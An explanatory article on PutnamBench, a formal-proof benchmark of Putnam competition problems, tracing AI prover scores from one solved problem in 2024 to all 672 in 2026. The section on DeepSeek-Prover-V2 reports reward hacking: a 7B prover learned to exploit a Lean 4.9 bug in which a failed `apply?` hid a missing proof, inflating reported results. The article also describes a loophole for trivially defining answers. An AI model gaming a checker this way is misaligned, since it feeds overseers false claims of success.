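# PutnamBench: how AI provers went from one solved problem to all 672

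## What PutnamBench tests, and why the first provers solved almost nothing

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, written in programming languages that let a computer check proofs. Researchers use it to test provers, AI systems that write such proofs. At its release in July 2024, the best methods proved one of its 640 problems in Lean, the language that most provers now use. The first report that a system had proved all 672 problems then in the collection came in August 2026.

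The Mathematical Association of America runs the competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and thousands take the exam each year. The exam has two three-hour sessions, each with six problems roughly in order of difficulty. A label such as 1988 B1 gives the year, the session (A or B) and the problem's position within it. Every problem requires a proof, even when the task is only to find a number. The exam carries 120 points, and the median score is typically zero, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* project page. The five highest scorers become Putnam Fellows, and in recent years they have regularly included former medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

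Human graders check proofs on the exam, but a computer can check a formal proof. The author states the theorem in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, then writes a series of commands, which Lean users call tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals still to prove. Once the list is empty, Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Proofs can cite definitions and theorems from a shared library, which for Lean is Mathlib.

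Two doctoral students and five undergraduates built the benchmark over several months (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, *PutnamBench*, 2024). They wrote 640 problems from the 1962 to 2023 exams in both Lean and Isabelle, and 412 in Coq, all by hand. Each statement took about 25 minutes to write, and a second person spent about ten minutes checking it. Algebra (253 problems) and analysis (226) are the most common subjects. Only nine problems involve probability, because the libraries contained too little probability theory to build on. The team wrote no proofs, so provers had none to copy, but nobody had confirmed that every statement could be proved.

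### An easy problem in Lean

Putnam 1988 B1 is among the easiest problems in the history of the exam. The task is to prove that every composite number (a product ab of two integers that are each at least 2) equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. The Lean statement is nearly the same sentence in symbols.

All the difficulty lies in finding x, y and z. Take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. All three are positive, since a and b are at least 2, and

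(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.

GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, found a Lean proof that follows this argument in nine short lines. The tactic `intro` names a and b and the assumptions about them. The next line, `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`, supplies the three values and is the only step that requires an idea. The rest of the proof shows that each value is positive and that the equation holds. `constructor` separates the first inequality from the remaining claims, and `linarith`, which proves linear inequalities automatically, proves it. Repeating these two commands proves the other two inequalities. Finally, `ring` multiplies out the equation and confirms that the two sides are equal.

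### Problems that ask for an answer

Roughly 60 percent of Putnam problems ask the competitor to find something and then prove it correct, so formalizing them requires turning a question into a theorem. Putnam 2008 B5 asks for all continuously differentiable functions f on the real numbers such that, for every rational q, f(q) is rational and has the same denominator as q. The answer is the functions x + n and −x + n, with n any integer. Earlier benchmarks such as miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, put the answer into the theorem, which can remove most of the difficulty. Tsoukalas and colleagues define the answer separately, as `solution`. Their theorem for B5 is that a function meets the condition exactly when it belongs to `solution`.

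This arrangement gives two tracks. In the with-answer track, the prover receives the correct set of functions and has to prove the theorem. In the no-answer track, it also has to find the set.

The no-answer track has a loophole, which Lean users spotted on the day of the release, in replies to Tsoukalas (2024) in *PutnamBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. A prover could define `solution` as "the functions that meet the condition", which makes the theorem trivial without identifying the functions. For a yes-or-no question, the prover could give the question itself as the answer. Mario Carneiro, one of the users, argued that the answer must have a recognizable final form, such as plain True or False, and that someone must check this outside the proof. Tsoukalas had not tried to define an acceptable form in general. A later prover paper, *h1* (2026), excludes such trivial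 solutions from its counts. The loophole did not affect the first experiments, which all used the with-answer track.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof fits the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement matches the exam problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman stress this limit in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five other Lean benchmarks. A statement that doesn't match the problem is called a misformalization. It may be far easier than the original because it leaves out part of the task, or it may be false, and so impossible to prove, because it lacks a necessary assumption. Scores can therefore be too high or too low. Some errors come from Lean's own conventions, under which division by zero gives 0, as does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers.

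Lean users began finding misformalizations within half an hour of the announcement. David Renshaw noticed that the statement of 2008 B5 gave the condition on f as a default value. Lean uses a default value only if the user supplies nothing else, so the theorem was about any condition. The published paper repairs the statement with an explicit assumption that specifies the condition. In August 2024 Eric Wieser traced nonsense in a handful of statements to a Lean setting, on by default, that turns an unknown name into a new variable and silently adds "for all" in front. If an author writes π but forgets to load the notation, π can become an arbitrary number.

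Errors in formalizing the area of a triangle lasted longer. The task in Putnam 2013 A5 is to show that if a certain type of inequality between areas of triangles holds for all points in the plane, it also holds for all points in space. In July 2024, Wieser noticed that the formal statement made the areas zero, which reduced the conclusion to 0 ≥ 0. By March 2025 the statement used a two-dimensional measure, but in a version of space where the distance between two points is the largest difference between their coordinates. Joseph Myers pointed out that the result matches no standard notion of area. He also thought it was hard to be confident in any formal statement before someone had formally proved it.

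Later work supports this. Runs of Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, led to the correction of 28 statements, but errors remained. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that can also disprove statements, and it disproved two in PutnamBench. One is 2017 B3, about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and for which f(2/3) = 3/2. The exam asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational, but the Lean text has `f 1/2`, which means f(1)/2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational. The other is 1974 B1, where the formal statement describes a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in five equal steps. An equilateral triangle with two doubled corners also fits that description. A sound prover can solve all 672 problems only on a version of the benchmark that corrects both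 statements.

PutnamBench does not have unusually many errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had merged 511 fixes of this kind by 2 October 2026, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026).

### A changing total, and the rules for entries

Volunteers sent in new problems as well as corrections, and by March 2025 the Lean set had grown to 657 problems. At most twelve of the 17 additions came from the 2024 exam, so some must be older problems. Logical Intelligence's web page *Aleph prover*, from December 2025, gives the previous record out of 660 problems and the new one out of 672. The last twelve are most likely the 2025 exam, since *h1* lists a 2025 portion of twelve problems. The Isabelle and Coq sets stayed at 640 and 412.

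Corrections can invalidate old scores, and so can updates to Lean and Mathlib, which change how hard a problem is to prove. Wieser defended both kinds of change, arguing that a frozen benchmark would reward systems for mastering a version of Lean that its users had abandoned. The change in the total number of problems hardly matters for the large rise in scores, since the total grew by only 5 percent, but it matters a good deal near the top, because two false problem statements are enough to rule out a perfect score.

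PutnamBench has a public leaderboard, which lists a result only if a paper or preprint describes the method. Entrants must apply privately and may not post their proofs publicly to confirm a result. The repository's maintainers also ask everyone else not to write formal proofs of the problems, so that solutions don't leak into training data.

### The experiments of 2024

Most scores are labeled pass@n, which means that the prover gets n attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if the checker accepts at least one of them. Repeated guessing is a sound method here, unlike on most tests, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A prover with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a chance of about 10 percent at pass@10 and more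 than 99 percent at pass@512.

The number n is less informative when each attempt is itself a long search. In Xue's (2026) chat thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos*, Jason Rute explained that some developers count only independent runs, each of which may call a language model thousands of times. Others write pass@64*1000, which means 64 runs of up to 1,000 calls each. Two systems with similar budgets can therefore have very different values of n.

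Tsoukalas and colleagues tried seven methods across the three languages:

| Language | Method | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 640 |
| Lean | COPRA | 1 search, 60 calls to GPT-4o | 1 of 640 |
| Lean | ReProver | standard search, with and without retrieval | 0 of 640 |
| Isabelle | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 640 |
| Isabelle | Draft-Sketch-Prove (DSP) | 10 attempts | 4 of 640 |
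| Isabelle | Sledgehammer | 120 seconds | 3 of 640 |
| Coq | GPT-4o | 10 attempts | 1 of 412 |
| Coq | COPRA | 1 search, 60 calls to GPT-4o | 1 of 412 |
| Coq | Tactician | 600 seconds | 0 of 412 |
| Coq | CoqHammer | 120 seconds | 0 of 412 |

On its own, GPT-4o wrote each proof in one pass after a few simple examples. COPRA uses the same model one step at a time. The model proposes a tactic, the proof language runs it, and the model receives the new goals or the error message, along with library lemmas that might help. COPRA can also undo a bad step. On 1988 B1 in Coq, it first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 for x, y and z, which gives 2ab instead of ab. It then backtracked and found 1, a − 1 and b − 1.

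ReProver uses a smaller model trained specially on Lean proofs. It retrieves lemmas from the library and uses them to predict tactics, which a search procedure tries out. It failed even on 1988 B1. Tsoukalas and colleagues suspect that a model of that size could not predict, when choosing x, y and z, that the choice would work after simplification.

DSP has a language model draft a proof in ordinary language and turn it into a formal sketch with gaps. Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to external automated solvers, then tries to fill the gaps.

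Across all languages, the methods solved six different problems. Sledgehammer alone, with no language model, proved three (1971 B1, 2001 A1 and 2012 A2), all about a set with a single operation. In 2001 A1, the operation obeys the rule (a ∗ b) ∗ a = b for all a and b, and the task is to prove that a ∗ (b ∗ a) = b. By the rule, a equals (b ∗ a) ∗ b. Substituting this for the first a in a ∗ (b ∗ a) gives ((b ∗ a) ∗ b) ∗ (b ∗ a), which equals b by the same rule. The proof needs only two substitutions, which mechanical search is good at finding. GPT-4o failed on the same problem in Lean because it assumed that the operation was associative. The other three solved problems were 1988 B1, 1986 B1 and 1995 A1. All six have very short proofs on paper.

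Tsoukalas and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor results. The provers could string together standard steps but often failed to invent new lemmas and arrange them into an intricate proof. They also made little use of the knowledge in the mathematical libraries. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments could not separate them. ReProver solved nothing with or without retrieval, so its results don't show how much the provers would gain from better access to Mathlib. Syntax was a more basic obstacle. GPT-4o kept writing in Lean 3, an older version of the language, even when the prompt told it to use Lean 4. The two versions are incompatible, so these proofs failed even if the mathematics was correct.

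### One attempt each for general models

Syntax was still the trouble in March 2025, when Tsoukalas gave newer general models one attempt at each of the 657 problems. Every model initially scored zero, but on 30 March Tsoukalas corrected the results after finding a bug in the evaluation code that had rejected a few correct proofs. DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had each solved one problem, while OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had just released, solved three. The o3-mini run cost about $20, or three cents a problem.

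Tsoukalas also posted failed attempts at 1988 B1 from four of the models. All four chose correct values for x, y and z but made errors afterwards: o3-mini wrote the `use` command in the wrong form, Gemini called a tactic that did not apply, Claude's closing calculation failed, and R1 did not introduce the assumptions that a and b are at least 2. The correct values are weak evidence of mathematical skill, since the 2024 paper prints a proof that the models may have seen. The attempts failed because of errors in the Lean code, which Lean reports as soon as it runs the proof.

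Tsoukalas therefore thought it critical to let the models revise their proofs using Lean's error messages, and also considered better retrieval from Mathlib important. Tsoukalas predicted that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might take first place on the leaderboard if it could revise its proof several times. The next day, a user called GasStationManager posted a correct proof of 1988 B1 by the same model, this time with a tool for running Lean and reading the errors. GPT-4o also proved it with the tool.

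## Models trained to write Lean proofs, from 8 problems to 581

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o could use Lean's error messages to repair a proof as they worked on it. Developers can also use Lean when training a model. They give the model many thousands of formal statements, let it attempt proofs and check every attempt with Lean. The accepted proofs become training examples, and the improved model then tries the statements that are still unsolved. Researchers call this cycle expert iteration. In reinforcement learning, each attempt receives a reward, typically 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded proofs more likely.

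Neither method needs people to write or grade proofs. Even misformalized problems do little harm, since a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid Lean proof that the model can learn from. Joseph Myers made this point in the chat thread of Tsoukalas and colleagues, using the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover. AlphaProof learned from a collection that included wrong statements, which it tried to disprove as well as prove.

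A model gets a reward only when it succeeds. It learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, and little from one it always solves. Much of the work on these provers therefore went into finding problems of the right difficulty.

The table gives the main results. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that training adjusts. The totals differ because PutnamBench kept growing.

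| System | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover (7B) | 3,200 attempts | 8 of 644 |
| Kimina-Prover (7B) | 192 attempts | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 1,024 attempts | 47 of 657 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 184 attempts, up to three proofs in each | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | 18 H20 GPU-days | 331 of 657 |
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56.1 percent |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 H20 GPU-days | 580 of 660 |
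| Pythagoras-Prover (32B) | 2,048 attempts | 93 of 672 |

### A model that writes its own exercises

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Dong and Ma published in early 2025, makes its own training problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) explains that one language model plays two roles. As the conjecturer, it writes new theorem statements. As the prover, it tries to prove both these and the original training statements, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the conjecturer learns to write statements that the current prover can only just prove. As the prover improves, those statements become easy, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones. The two roles cooperate, unlike the opponents in self-play for games such as chess.

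The method's conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the statements that prompt them are varied, and training can become unstable because the problems keep changing.

STP led the leaderboard in March 2025 with eight problems. It had solved seven with 128 attempts per problem, and 25 times as many attempts added only one more. Goedel-Prover-SFT, a model of the same size, went from six problems to seven when its attempts rose from 32 to 512. For nearly all of PutnamBench, the chance of success per attempt was still so close to zero that repeated sampling did not help. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes how Goedel-Prover's developers automatically translated problems in ordinary language into Lean and trained a series of provers, each on the proofs that earlier ones had found. Kimina-Prover reached ten problems after training on formal proofs to which a general model had added reasoning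 in ordinary language.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: splitting theorems to make training data

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover with 671 billion parameters that solved several times as many problems. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, began with hard theorems that a 7-billion-parameter prover could not prove in one piece. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a general model, to plan each proof in ordinary language and write the plan as a Lean sketch, a series of subgoals that each end in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. For example, a sketch for proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6 could have one subgoal for divisibility by 2 and another for divisibility by 3, then combine the two.

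The pipeline turns each subgoal into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as assumptions, and the 7B prover tries to prove each one. Once it has proved them all, their proofs replace the placeholders and the sketch becomes a complete proof. Ren and colleagues attached each complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning, which gave them a few hundred examples of a plan in words followed by a formal proof. They trained the 671B model on these and on a larger set of proofs from expert iteration that had no reasoning attached. They also used the subgoals as easier exercises in expert iteration.

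Reinforcement learning came next. Each round used 256 problems with 32 attempts at each, and the training method compared every attempt with the others on the same problem. If 4 of the 32 succeed, the average reward is 0.125, so a success is 0.875 above the average and a failure is 0.125 below it. If all 32 fail, their rewards are identical and comparing them doesn't help training, so the team chose problems that the model could sometimes solve. Early in training, the model's proofs often didn't follow its own plans. A penalty for leaving out planned lemmas corrected this and improved accuracy, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

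On PutnamBench, the model reasons in words and then writes the whole proof at once, without feedback from Lean. With reasoning, it solved 22 problems in 32 attempts and 49 in 1,024. Without reasoning, it solved 9 in 32 attempts and 16 in 1,024. Judging by the averages on miniF2F, reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long. It is still the better use of computing power, because 32 attempts with reasoning would produce about a quarter as much text as 1,024 attempts without it, and they solved more problems.

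DeepSeek's prover also wrote proofs that looked different from those of earlier models. It broke them into many small steps, and one ran to about ten pages. Floris van Doorn, a Lean user, had felt that some earlier models mostly learned to supply two useful arguments to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities.

### 49, 62 or 47 problems

DeepSeek's paper reports 49 of 658 problems solved. Nine of the 658 were incompatible with the team's old version of Lean, so the model never attempted them. The leaderboard lists 47 of 657. George Tsoukalas explained the difference in June 2025 in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) had started. He ran all 49 proofs through SafeVerify, which compares a submission with the original statement and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel, and all of them passed. But two of the formal statements contained errors that made them much too easy,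 and the count fell to 47 once the DeepSeek team had the corrected versions.

A checker bug invalidated none of the 49 proofs, but it did invalidate a larger claim in the paper. Ren and colleagues originally reported that a 7B version of the prover had solved 13 problems that the large model had not, for a combined total of 62. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, and the large model never did.

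The day after the release, Wang Jingting noticed that the two proofs printed as examples of this skill, for 2005 A4 and 2007 B4, seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. If the search fails, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Thomas Zhu, another Lean user, found that in Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, a failed `apply?` could suppress this warning and other error messages when the proof also contained an expression such as `Cardinal.toNat`. Lean then printed no warning or error, but it did not add the theorem to its proved results.

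The fault was in the program around Lean, not in the kernel, which had not accepted a false proof. The program apparently took the absence of error messages as success, and training then rewarded the model for producing none. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to get the reward without doing the task.

DeepSeek later revised the paper to acknowledge that the 7B model had passed several PutnamBench problems in this way. The bug probably also explains much of an odd result in the original version, where, without reasoning, the 7B model solved 23 problems and the 671B model only 16. The 671B model may also have benefited from the bug. One of the published miniF2F proofs used the same trick, and when that proof disappeared from the revised release, the 671B model's count fell by one.

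### Goedel-Prover-V2: a smaller model that revises its proofs

In July 2025 a team led from Princeton announced Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters that solved 86 problems. It is about 20 times smaller than DeepSeek's prover, and Davis (2025), in *Discussion*, was impressed that a model this small could set a record.

Its developers used three main techniques. First, to get problems of suitable difficulty, they had a language model write simpler and harder variants of existing ones, so that a prover that failed on a problem could learn from an easier version. Second, they trained the model to revise its proofs up to twice using Lean's errors. Third, they used model averaging, which combines the parameters of an earlier and a later version of the model. Long training tends to make a model produce the same few proofs, so extra attempts add little. Averaging restores some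 of the variety.

Results with 32 attempts per problem give some idea of where the improvement came from. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 problems solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and 43 by Goedel-Prover-V2 without self-correction and 57 with it. Goedel-Prover-V2, the smaller model, thus solved nearly twice as many problems even without error messages. Better training must explain much of that lead, but the two provers also started from different base models, and the counts don't separate the effects of graded problems and averaging.

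The increase from 43 to 57 comes from self-correction, but each attempt can then contain three full proofs. Pass@184 therefore allows up to 552 proofs per problem, just over half the 1,024 attempts from a model 20 times the size.

### Seed-Prover: proving one lemma at a time

ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from the summer of 2025, solved about half of PutnamBench. DeepSeek had split theorems into lemmas to make training data, but Seed-Prover also does so while working on a test problem. It proposes lemmas that might help, tries to prove each one separately and keeps those whose proofs Lean accepts. Later attempts can build on the stored lemmas, and the system uses Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs.

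Saving proved lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts a long proof needs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. A single attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the model needs 1,024 attempts on average. If it can keep each lemma it proves, it needs about two attempts per lemma, or 20 in all. Long proofs benefit most from saved progress, although real lemmas are not independent and the model first has to find the right ones.

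Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, learns to use tools during training. The model can check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program while working on a proof. Reinforcement learning rewards the sequences of actions that end in a proof, so the model learns when a tool is worth using. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines most of the methods known by then, including repeated revision, splitting into lemmas and the informal drafts of Draft-Sketch-Prove.

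ByteDance's papers report 331 problems solved by Seed-Prover and 580 by version 1.5, while the leaderboard lists 329 and 581. The papers' percentages, 50.4 and 87.9, fit totals of 657 and 660 problems. These differences don't affect the comparison between the two versions.

Seed-Prover uses a lot of computing power. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a table of results from several papers, lists 18 GPU-days per problem for Seed-Prover and 10 for version 1.5, where a GPU-day is one day's work by one Nvidia H20 chip. At 10 GPU-days for each of 660 problems, a full run would take a single chip about 18 years. Version 1.5 solved some 250 more problems than its predecessor using little more than half the GPU-days per problem, so extra computing power at test time can't explain the rise. Because the model is closed, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from a stronger base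 model and how much from training it to use tools.

AlphaProof solved 56.1 percent with 500 days of computing per problem on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. A TPU-day and an H20 GPU-day are different amounts of computing, so AlphaProof did not necessarily use exactly 50 times as much as Seed-Prover 1.5. It also uses its computing time differently, building proofs step by step with a tree search. For a hard problem, it can generate many variations of the statement and train on them with reinforcement learning before returning to the original. That method had helped AlphaProof reach the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where some problems took it up to three days.

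### Pythagoras-Prover: how far plain sampling goes

Pythagoras-Prover, from June 2026, went back to a simpler method. It writes a complete proof, and if Lean rejects it, starts again from scratch. The 32B version solved 48 problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. Making 64 times as many attempts did not quite double the number of problems solved, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts added only five.

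Leang and colleagues used the model's predecessor, Goedel-Prover-V2, to write proofs for most of the training set. They translated ordinary problems into Lean with a tool from the Goedel team, kept only proofs that Lean accepted, and arranged the problems from easy to hard. For failed problems, they sorted Lean's errors into seven types and had language models write simpler variants aimed at the step that had gone wrong. The checked set held about 800,000 examples.

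They then gave up strict checking to get more data. A language model rewrote each statement in five ways, for example as a simpler case, a generalization or a lemma. Pythagoras-Prover wrote one proof for each new statement, and the team kept it without running Lean, because checking every proof would have taken too much computation. Lean accepted 87.8 percent of a random sample of 2,000, so roughly one in eight of these training proofs was wrong, but training can evidently tolerate some bad examples.

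Reinforcement learning improved the results only a little further. Leang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of the training set, from which the model had already learned most of what it could. Another likely reason is that Goedel-Prover-V2 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the model got part of the benefit by learning from its proofs.

Leang and colleagues also asked whether fresh attempts are a better use of computing power than self-correction. Counting attempts is unfair, because a model that revises a proof has to process the old proof and its errors too. They therefore estimated how many times the model relates a new token (a word or piece of a word) to an earlier one. For an input of m tokens and an output of a tokens, this comes to

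ma + a(a + 1)/2.

A fresh attempt takes about 285 tokens of input and produces about 18,700, which gives roughly 181 million. For Pythagoras-Prover's 1,024 attempts, the total is 1.85 × 10¹¹. Goedel-Prover-V2's 184 attempts with self-correction come to 1.95 × 10¹¹, because the second and third rounds each start from about 8,000 tokens of input and produce more than 20,000. With nearly equal totals by this measure, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86.

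This is closer to a tie than to a win for fresh attempts. The two models were trained differently, and Pythagoras-Prover generated about 19 million tokens per problem, compared with 12 million for the self-correcting model, so self-correction comes out ahead by token count. Self-correction also solved more problems at 32 attempts, 57 compared with 48. It can fail when the first version contains a basic logical error, because revisions often keep the error, while a fresh attempt might avoid it.

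The tests ran on a release candidate of Lean 4.9, the version in which `apply?` could hide a missing proof. It would therefore be worthwhile to check these 93 independently, as Tsoukalas did with DeepSeek's proofs.

Leang and colleagues call 93 solved problems the best open-source result on PutnamBench, which is true only for single models of this kind. Hilbert, an open system that includes Goedel-Prover-V2, had already solved 70 percent of the problems.

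## General models working in a loop with Lean, up to all 672 problems

Hilbert's developers combined an existing prover with a general language model, and most of the record scores since then have come from general models too. Such a model runs inside a harness, a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and passes Lean's errors back to it. On the January 2026 leaderboard, reprinted by Requena and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 solves 28 problems with ten tool calls, and a harness called Ax-Prover solves 91 with about 100 calls on average. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* tested coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own. The best setup in that test proved 213 problems around December 2025.

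### Revision, memory and search

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase as a simple baseline for harnesses of this kind. In each round, the model receives the theorem, may search once for useful lemmas, and writes a complete proof. Lean compiles the proof and returns any errors, along with the goals the model left open. The model updates a short set of notes on what it has learned, and the next round starts from the notes, the last proof and Lean's feedback. When a proof compiles without gaps, a second language model checks that the theorem is unchanged and looks for tricks. The loop runs for at most 50 rounds.

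The team tested which parts matter by adding them one at a time to Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random PutnamBench problems. Without a loop, the model solved about 5 percent of the problems with 20 independent attempts at each. Letting the model see its last proof and Lean's errors brought the largest gain, as Tsoukalas had expected in March 2025.

Memory was the second most useful addition. A model that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. Showing it the last five attempts helped, but the notes worked better, leading to about 7 percent more proofs at 20 percent lower cost. Search tools for Mathlib and the web added the least. The full system, when allowed more reasoning, solved 54.7 percent of PutnamBench in one run per problem.

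Search probably helped AxProverBase only a little because the model could search just once per round, before it wrote anything. In *h1*, a later harness from Meta, the model can look things up at any point. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of the same 100 problems, but only 49 without its tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of code. AxProverBase's web search also makes its result harder to interpret, since solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online.

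### Hilbert: a plan for every hard subgoal

Hilbert, by researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego, adds explicit planning to the loop. Its best run used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason in ordinary language and Goedel-Prover-V2 to write Lean proofs. It works as follows:

1. The prover tries the theorem directly.
2. If that fails, the system retrieves relevant theorems from Mathlib, and the general model writes an informal proof.
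3. The general model turns the informal proof into a Lean sketch, like those in DeepSeek's training pipeline, and Lean checks that the subgoals together imply the theorem.
4. The system extracts each subgoal as a separate theorem and returns to step 1.

If a subgoal is still too hard, the system writes an informal proof of it and a sketch that splits it into smaller subgoals. Once every subgoal has a proof, the system combines the proofs and Lean checks the result.

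Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems in September 2025, with an average of 1,840 attempts per problem. With gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model from OpenAI, it solved only 88, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*. That is two more than Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved by itself. Unless the two runs had very different budgets, recursion helped little without a strong model to write the plans.

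Hilbert's developers did not track how much computation it used to solve the 462 problems. In a separate run with one attempt per problem, Hilbert solved 55.9 percent, about the same as AxProverBase, which used less than a hundredth as many tokens. But AxProverBase used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show that its design is better.

### Aleph Prover: four runs with rising budgets

Logical Intelligence built Aleph to prove that software is correct, and has published only an outline of how it works. In that outline, language models split the problem into subproblems, write Lean proofs of these, and change the plan depending on which proofs succeed. The company says it used GPT-5.2 with Aleph for the 668 result.

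The company first ran Aleph on every problem with a spending limit of $100 each, then reran it on the unsolved problems with higher limits. The table gives averages for the problems newly solved in each run. The averages in the last row come from subtracting the earlier totals, so the time and length are approximate.

| Report | Limit per problem | Solved in total | Average cost | Highest cost | Average time | Lines per proof |
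|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | $100 | 500 of 660 | $23 | $103 | 2 h 48 min | 730 |
| 22 December 2025 | $300 | 637 of 672 | $167 | $377 | 13 h 34 min | 1,285 |
| 6 January 2026 | $1,000 | 668 of 672 | $349 | $1,012 | 25 h 56 min | 1,887 |
| 25 August 2026 | $500 more | 672 of 672 | $1,084 | $1,469 | about 18 h | about 5,300 |

All 672 solutions together cost $49,713.80, or an average of $73.98 each, by Logical Intelligence's count, which includes failed attempts in earlier runs. The cheapest solution cost nine cents. The proofs range from 7 to 7,598 lines. The spending limits were soft, and Logical Intelligence changed both the budget and the models between runs, switching to more expensive models for the second.

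### The 28 corrected statements

Aleph had the exam problem in English as well as the Lean statement, so it could compare the two. When they didn't match, it proposed a correction and proved the corrected version. It did this for 15 problems in the second run, 12 in the third and one more by August. A prover that helps to write its own theorem could make it too easy, so these changes need checking. Company staff checked every correction by hand, and the PutnamBench maintainers accepted all 28 into the official set. In its January account of the 668 result, the company wrote that Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 of the original statements.

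For these 28 problems, the reported costs leave out what Aleph spent before the correction. The earlier attempts were at a different theorem, often a false one, so they are weak evidence of how hard the real problem is. But anyone using Aleph on statements of similar quality would have to pay for such attempts too. If all the earlier attempts had reached their limits, they would have cost about $7,700, adding about 15 percent to the total.

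### Other systems near the top

By 27 August, another system had joined Aleph on the leaderboard with all 672 problems solved. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One agent writes a proof, and a second reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning and sends back specific objections. This repeats until the reviewer has no objections and a separate program, Comparator, confirms that the proof matches the original statement. The system also keeps a library of lemmas from accepted proofs to use on later problems. The run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $44.50 per problem.

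Zhang and colleagues also list 672 for a closed system from the company Harmonic and 658 for Leanstral, an open prover from Mistral.

Maestro solved 669 problems. Li and colleagues designed it to address a weakness of recursive systems like Hilbert, which respond to every failure by splitting the subgoal again. A proof attempt may fail because the prover lacks a useful fact, the subgoal is false, or the whole plan is bad. Maestro's provers therefore send a diagnosis of each failure to a single coordinator. The coordinator can add a missing lemma that several branches need, correct a false one, or discard part of the plan, including lemmas already proved.

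Goedel-Architect, from the team behind Goedel-Prover, writes its plan as a blueprint, a graph of which lemmas depend on which. Separate agents prove the lemmas, and the system can revise the blueprint up to 16 times in one attempt. It solved 597 problems with models from DeepSeek. In July 2026 it reached 642, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for part of the work.

### Do elaborate designs help?

These systems differ in design and language model, so their scores alone can't show whether planning, reviewing or coordinating is worth the effort. h1 tested this by running a simple loop with the same or nearly the same models.

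In h1, the model edits a Lean file in small steps and receives the errors and open goals after each edit. When the model submits the file, SafeVerify checks it. After a rejection or a fixed number of steps, a language model summarizes the progress, and work continues from the same file with the summary in place of the full history. The model is free to write a plan or split the theorem, but the harness doesn't prompt it to.

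| Language model | Harness | Solved of 672 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect, one attempt | 508 | $0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | h1, with a low spending limit | 508 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | Goedel-Architect, four attempts with informal proofs supplied | 597 | $1.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | h1 | 598 | $1.08 |
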